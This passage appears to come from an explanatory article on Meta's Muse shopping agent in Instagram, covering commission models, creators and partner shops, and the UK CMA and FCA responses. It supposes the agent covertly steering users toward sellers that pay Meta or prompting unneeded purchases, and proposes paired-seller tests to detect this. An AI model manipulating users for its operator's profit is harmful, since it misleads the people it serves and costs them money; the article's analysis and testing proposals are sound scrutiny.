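| How Meta might charge | Meta earns from hotel A ($450) | Meta earns from hotel B ($495) | What would raise Meta's income |
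|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | $0 | $0 | Neither choice |
| $20 from any hotel | $20 | $20 | Booking something instead of nothing |
| 10% from any hotel | $45 | $49.50 | Booking, and choosing the dearer hotel |
| 10% from partner hotels only, with B a partner | $0 | $49.50 | Choosing the partner |

Charging every hotel a flat fee would be fairly harmless to someone who has already decided to travel, but it would still give Meta a reason to encourage trips. Charging only partner hotels would create the strongest conflict of interest in choosing between these two hotels, because Meta would earn nothing if Muse chose the cheaper one.

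User control is the least convincing part of the reply about loyalty. It works well against actions the user doesn't want, such as an email to the wrong person. But in the example of the two hotels, the user wants a room and willingly approves the payment. They would need to know about hotel A and the commission for their control to help.

### Is there evidence that Muse steers people?

There is no good public evidence so far that Muse steers users towards results that benefit Meta, in Instagram or anywhere else. British regulators have not accused it of doing so, though on the day of the UK launch the CMA had not yet examined how Muse works in practice. The CMA's research paper describes steering by agents as a risk but reports no experiments that measure it.

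This is only weak evidence that Muse serves the user. The agent is three months old, and the Instagram thread has existed for less than two weeks. Meta may not yet earn money from purchases, in which case it doesn't yet have its strongest reason to steer people. Even if Muse doesn't steer people now, it might do so if Meta introduces commissions.

A useful test would have Muse choose between pairs of sellers that match on price, quality and delivery, where only one has a commercial relationship with Meta. If Muse is neutral, it should choose the connected seller about half the time. Over 40 comparisons, a neutral agent could easily pick the connected seller 60% of the time by luck, but over 400 it would rarely exceed 55%, so a result of 60% would be strong evidence of a preference.

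Even that result would need interpreting, because Muse may handle partners' websites better than others. If it completes 99% of orders at one shop and 80% at another, an agent serving the user should often prefer the first. Testers would have to determine whether Muse chose a shop for its reliability or for Meta's financial benefit. Meta could test this far more easily than outsiders could, by changing only the information about which shops pay it and checking whether Muse's choices change.

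Such a test should also include cases where the best choice is to buy nothing. An agent that always finds the cheapest shoes may look loyal in every comparison and still regularly persuade people to buy shoes they don't need.

### Why the Instagram inbox matters

Muse's 11 million users are a small fraction of the people who use Instagram. Putting the agent in the inbox lets Meta reach many of the rest, and at that scale even a slight preference for certain sellers would affect a lot of spending. If a million people each made one $400 purchase a year through Muse, and the agent moved 3% of them to a different seller, it would shift $12 million in annual sales without those users noticing anything unusual.

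Saved posts also reveal what people may want to buy before they have started shopping. Someone who searches for "Lisbon hotel March" has already decided to travel, while someone who has saved six reels of Lisbon may only be daydreaming, and a suggestion from Muse could lead them to book. That is good for a user who has wanted to go for years and never got round to planning it, but less good for one who can't afford the trip.

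Meta wants Muse to suggest tasks to users. Zuckerberg has said that many people don't know what to do with AI, and that an agent able to suggest useful tasks would solve much of that problem. According to Social Media Today, Meta is developing a library of ideas based on how people with similar interests or needs use Muse. Meta decides which kinds of suggestion Muse makes, and this can influence what people buy. An offer to sort recipes costs the user nothing, for example, while an offer to find a hotel may lead them to spend hundreds of dollars.

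Muse also gives people less reason to leave Instagram. Before, someone who liked a pair of shoes in a reel usually had to open a browser, where they would see other shops and perhaps a critical review. Now, Faisal says, they can forward the post and have Muse compare prices without switching apps. Social Media Today adds that Muse can handle purchases in its own chat. This is convenient, but it means that Meta both shows people the shoes and, through Muse, judges whether they are a good buy.

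Leaving Muse may become harder with time. The CMA warns that people may find it difficult to move an agent's memory to another provider, which weakens competition. After a year, Muse might have stored a family's shoe sizes, allergies and favourite airline seats. Switching to a rival that gave better advice would mean providing all of that again, so a user might put up with an agent that somewhat favours Meta's interests over their own.

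### Creators, partner shops and services that refuse agents

Instagram is offering creators an agent that could help them earn more. Hutchinson (2026), in *How can Instagram creators use Muse AI agents?*, reported that Muse can alert them to possible collaborations, compare an offer with industry averages, and suggest a strategy for their account. Creators must first give Muse access to their Instagram information. The comparison could be valuable to a creator without a manager. If a brand offers $400 for a reel and similar creators usually get $700, Muse can point out the difference before the creator accepts.

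That advice can also involve a conflict of interest. Muse might tell a creator to post more reels, which would give Instagram more material to show next to ads. Posting more may well help the creator too, but they have reason to ask whether Muse would ever recommend spending the time on a newsletter or a rival app.

Creators may also lose money when Muse works for their followers. Many earn a commission when a viewer buys through their link. If a follower forwards a reel about shoes to Muse and it finds the same pair at a cheaper shop, the creator earns nothing, even though the reel made the shoes attractive. Someone who gets a shopping list from Muse for a recipe reel may never open the creator's website, where the full recipe appears beside paid advertisements. In both cases Muse serves its user but can hurt the people whose posts it depends on. The size of these losses is unknown, and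 some creators will gain followers from people who finally cook the recipe.

On 30 October, before Muse reached Instagram, Britain's CMA (2026) opened an investigation into related concerns that Meta's terms unfairly harm news publishers and other content businesses.

For shops, it may matter most whether they have an arrangement with Meta. In the UK, Meta has partnered with large retailers including Marks & Spencer, Currys, Argos, Sainsbury's and ASOS. Hutchinson quotes Meta as saying that users can connect their accounts with some partners, so that Muse can repeat their usual order or find a booking. With others, Muse can navigate the website from the first day. Hutchinson doesn't report whether either side pays the other. The UK launch left out the Instagram thread, so these arrangements don't yet affect what people buy from their inbox.

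A partnership can shift sales to the partner without any payment or bias in Muse's recommendations. Repeating last week's groceries from a connected supermarket takes one message, while moving to a cheaper supermarket means creating an account and rebuilding the list. Most people will repeat the order. If their weekly basket costs £90 at the connected supermarket and £80 at the other, they spend an extra £520 a year. Some would willingly pay that to avoid the work, but an agent serving the user would occasionally tell them how much they could save by switching.

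Other services don't want agents at all. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. This is understandable, because an agent can check for a cancelled table every minute, all night, and people who book by hand would rarely get one. But someone who asks Muse to book a table could lose their Resy account, and a loyal agent should warn them before it tries.

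Refusals also distort recommendations. If Muse can book only some restaurants, it may recommend those over a better one that the user would have to book by hand. Meta might gain from this, because completing a booking makes Muse look more capable than giving the user a phone number does. Muse could avoid this by recommending the best restaurant first, then explaining that it can't make the booking.

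### What the competition and financial regulators said

In the UK, the CMA has the most direct power over disloyal agents. In a statement on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said it had been in discussions with Meta for several weeks and that Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer for consumers. The CMA didn't specify which terms had changed, so it is unclear whether any of them concern recommendations or payments from sellers.

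According to the CMA, consumer law applies to AI agents as it does to any other product. Companies must not mislead people or leave out key information, and an agent must work the way they present it. Their terms should not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. The CMA puts the duty to deal with the risks on the supplier because, it says, the supplier will always have far more information than the customer about how the agent works. The CMA is still in discussions with Meta. Faisal quotes the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, as saying it must now "examine carefully how Muse actually works in practice".

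The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), its guidance for businesses, includes an example very close to the two-hotel case, in which an agent finds the cheapest deals matching a customer's preferences. Under the guidance, the business should clearly disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results, and any links with suppliers. If Meta took a commission from hotel B, it would very likely have to tell users. A company that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected.

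Disclosure would make steering easier to spot but wouldn't remove Meta's reason to do it. Users could learn to ignore a general notice such as "Meta may earn a commission from some bookings" if it appeared under every answer. "Hotel B pays Meta $49.50; hotel A is $45 cheaper and pays nothing" would be much more useful, because the user could act on it. The law may also go beyond requiring disclosure. In its research paper, the CMA takes the view that steering consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful.

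The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, published its own expectations on the same day. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The FCA mainly warns that a company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, explains that the problem arises when an agent moves from giving information to acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as their makers add features.

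*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. Booking the Lisbon hotel with the user's own card does not closely resemble most of these. If Muse suggested spreading the $450 over six months and arranged the credit, it would be much closer to credit broking. The FCA also asks financial firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent has instructed, so a bank could refuse some of them.

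The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) notes that the FCA issued its warning without naming any company, although the warning followed the Muse launch and the agent can do things like renew car insurance. Meta had already limited the UK version. Faisal reports that it can't initially read bank statements or access balances, investments or mortgage details, and that Meta promised to consult regulators and obtain any necessary licences before connecting Muse to UK banks. These limits also reduce what a disloyal agent could do, since knowing a user's bank balance would make it much better at judging how expensive a hotel they would accept.
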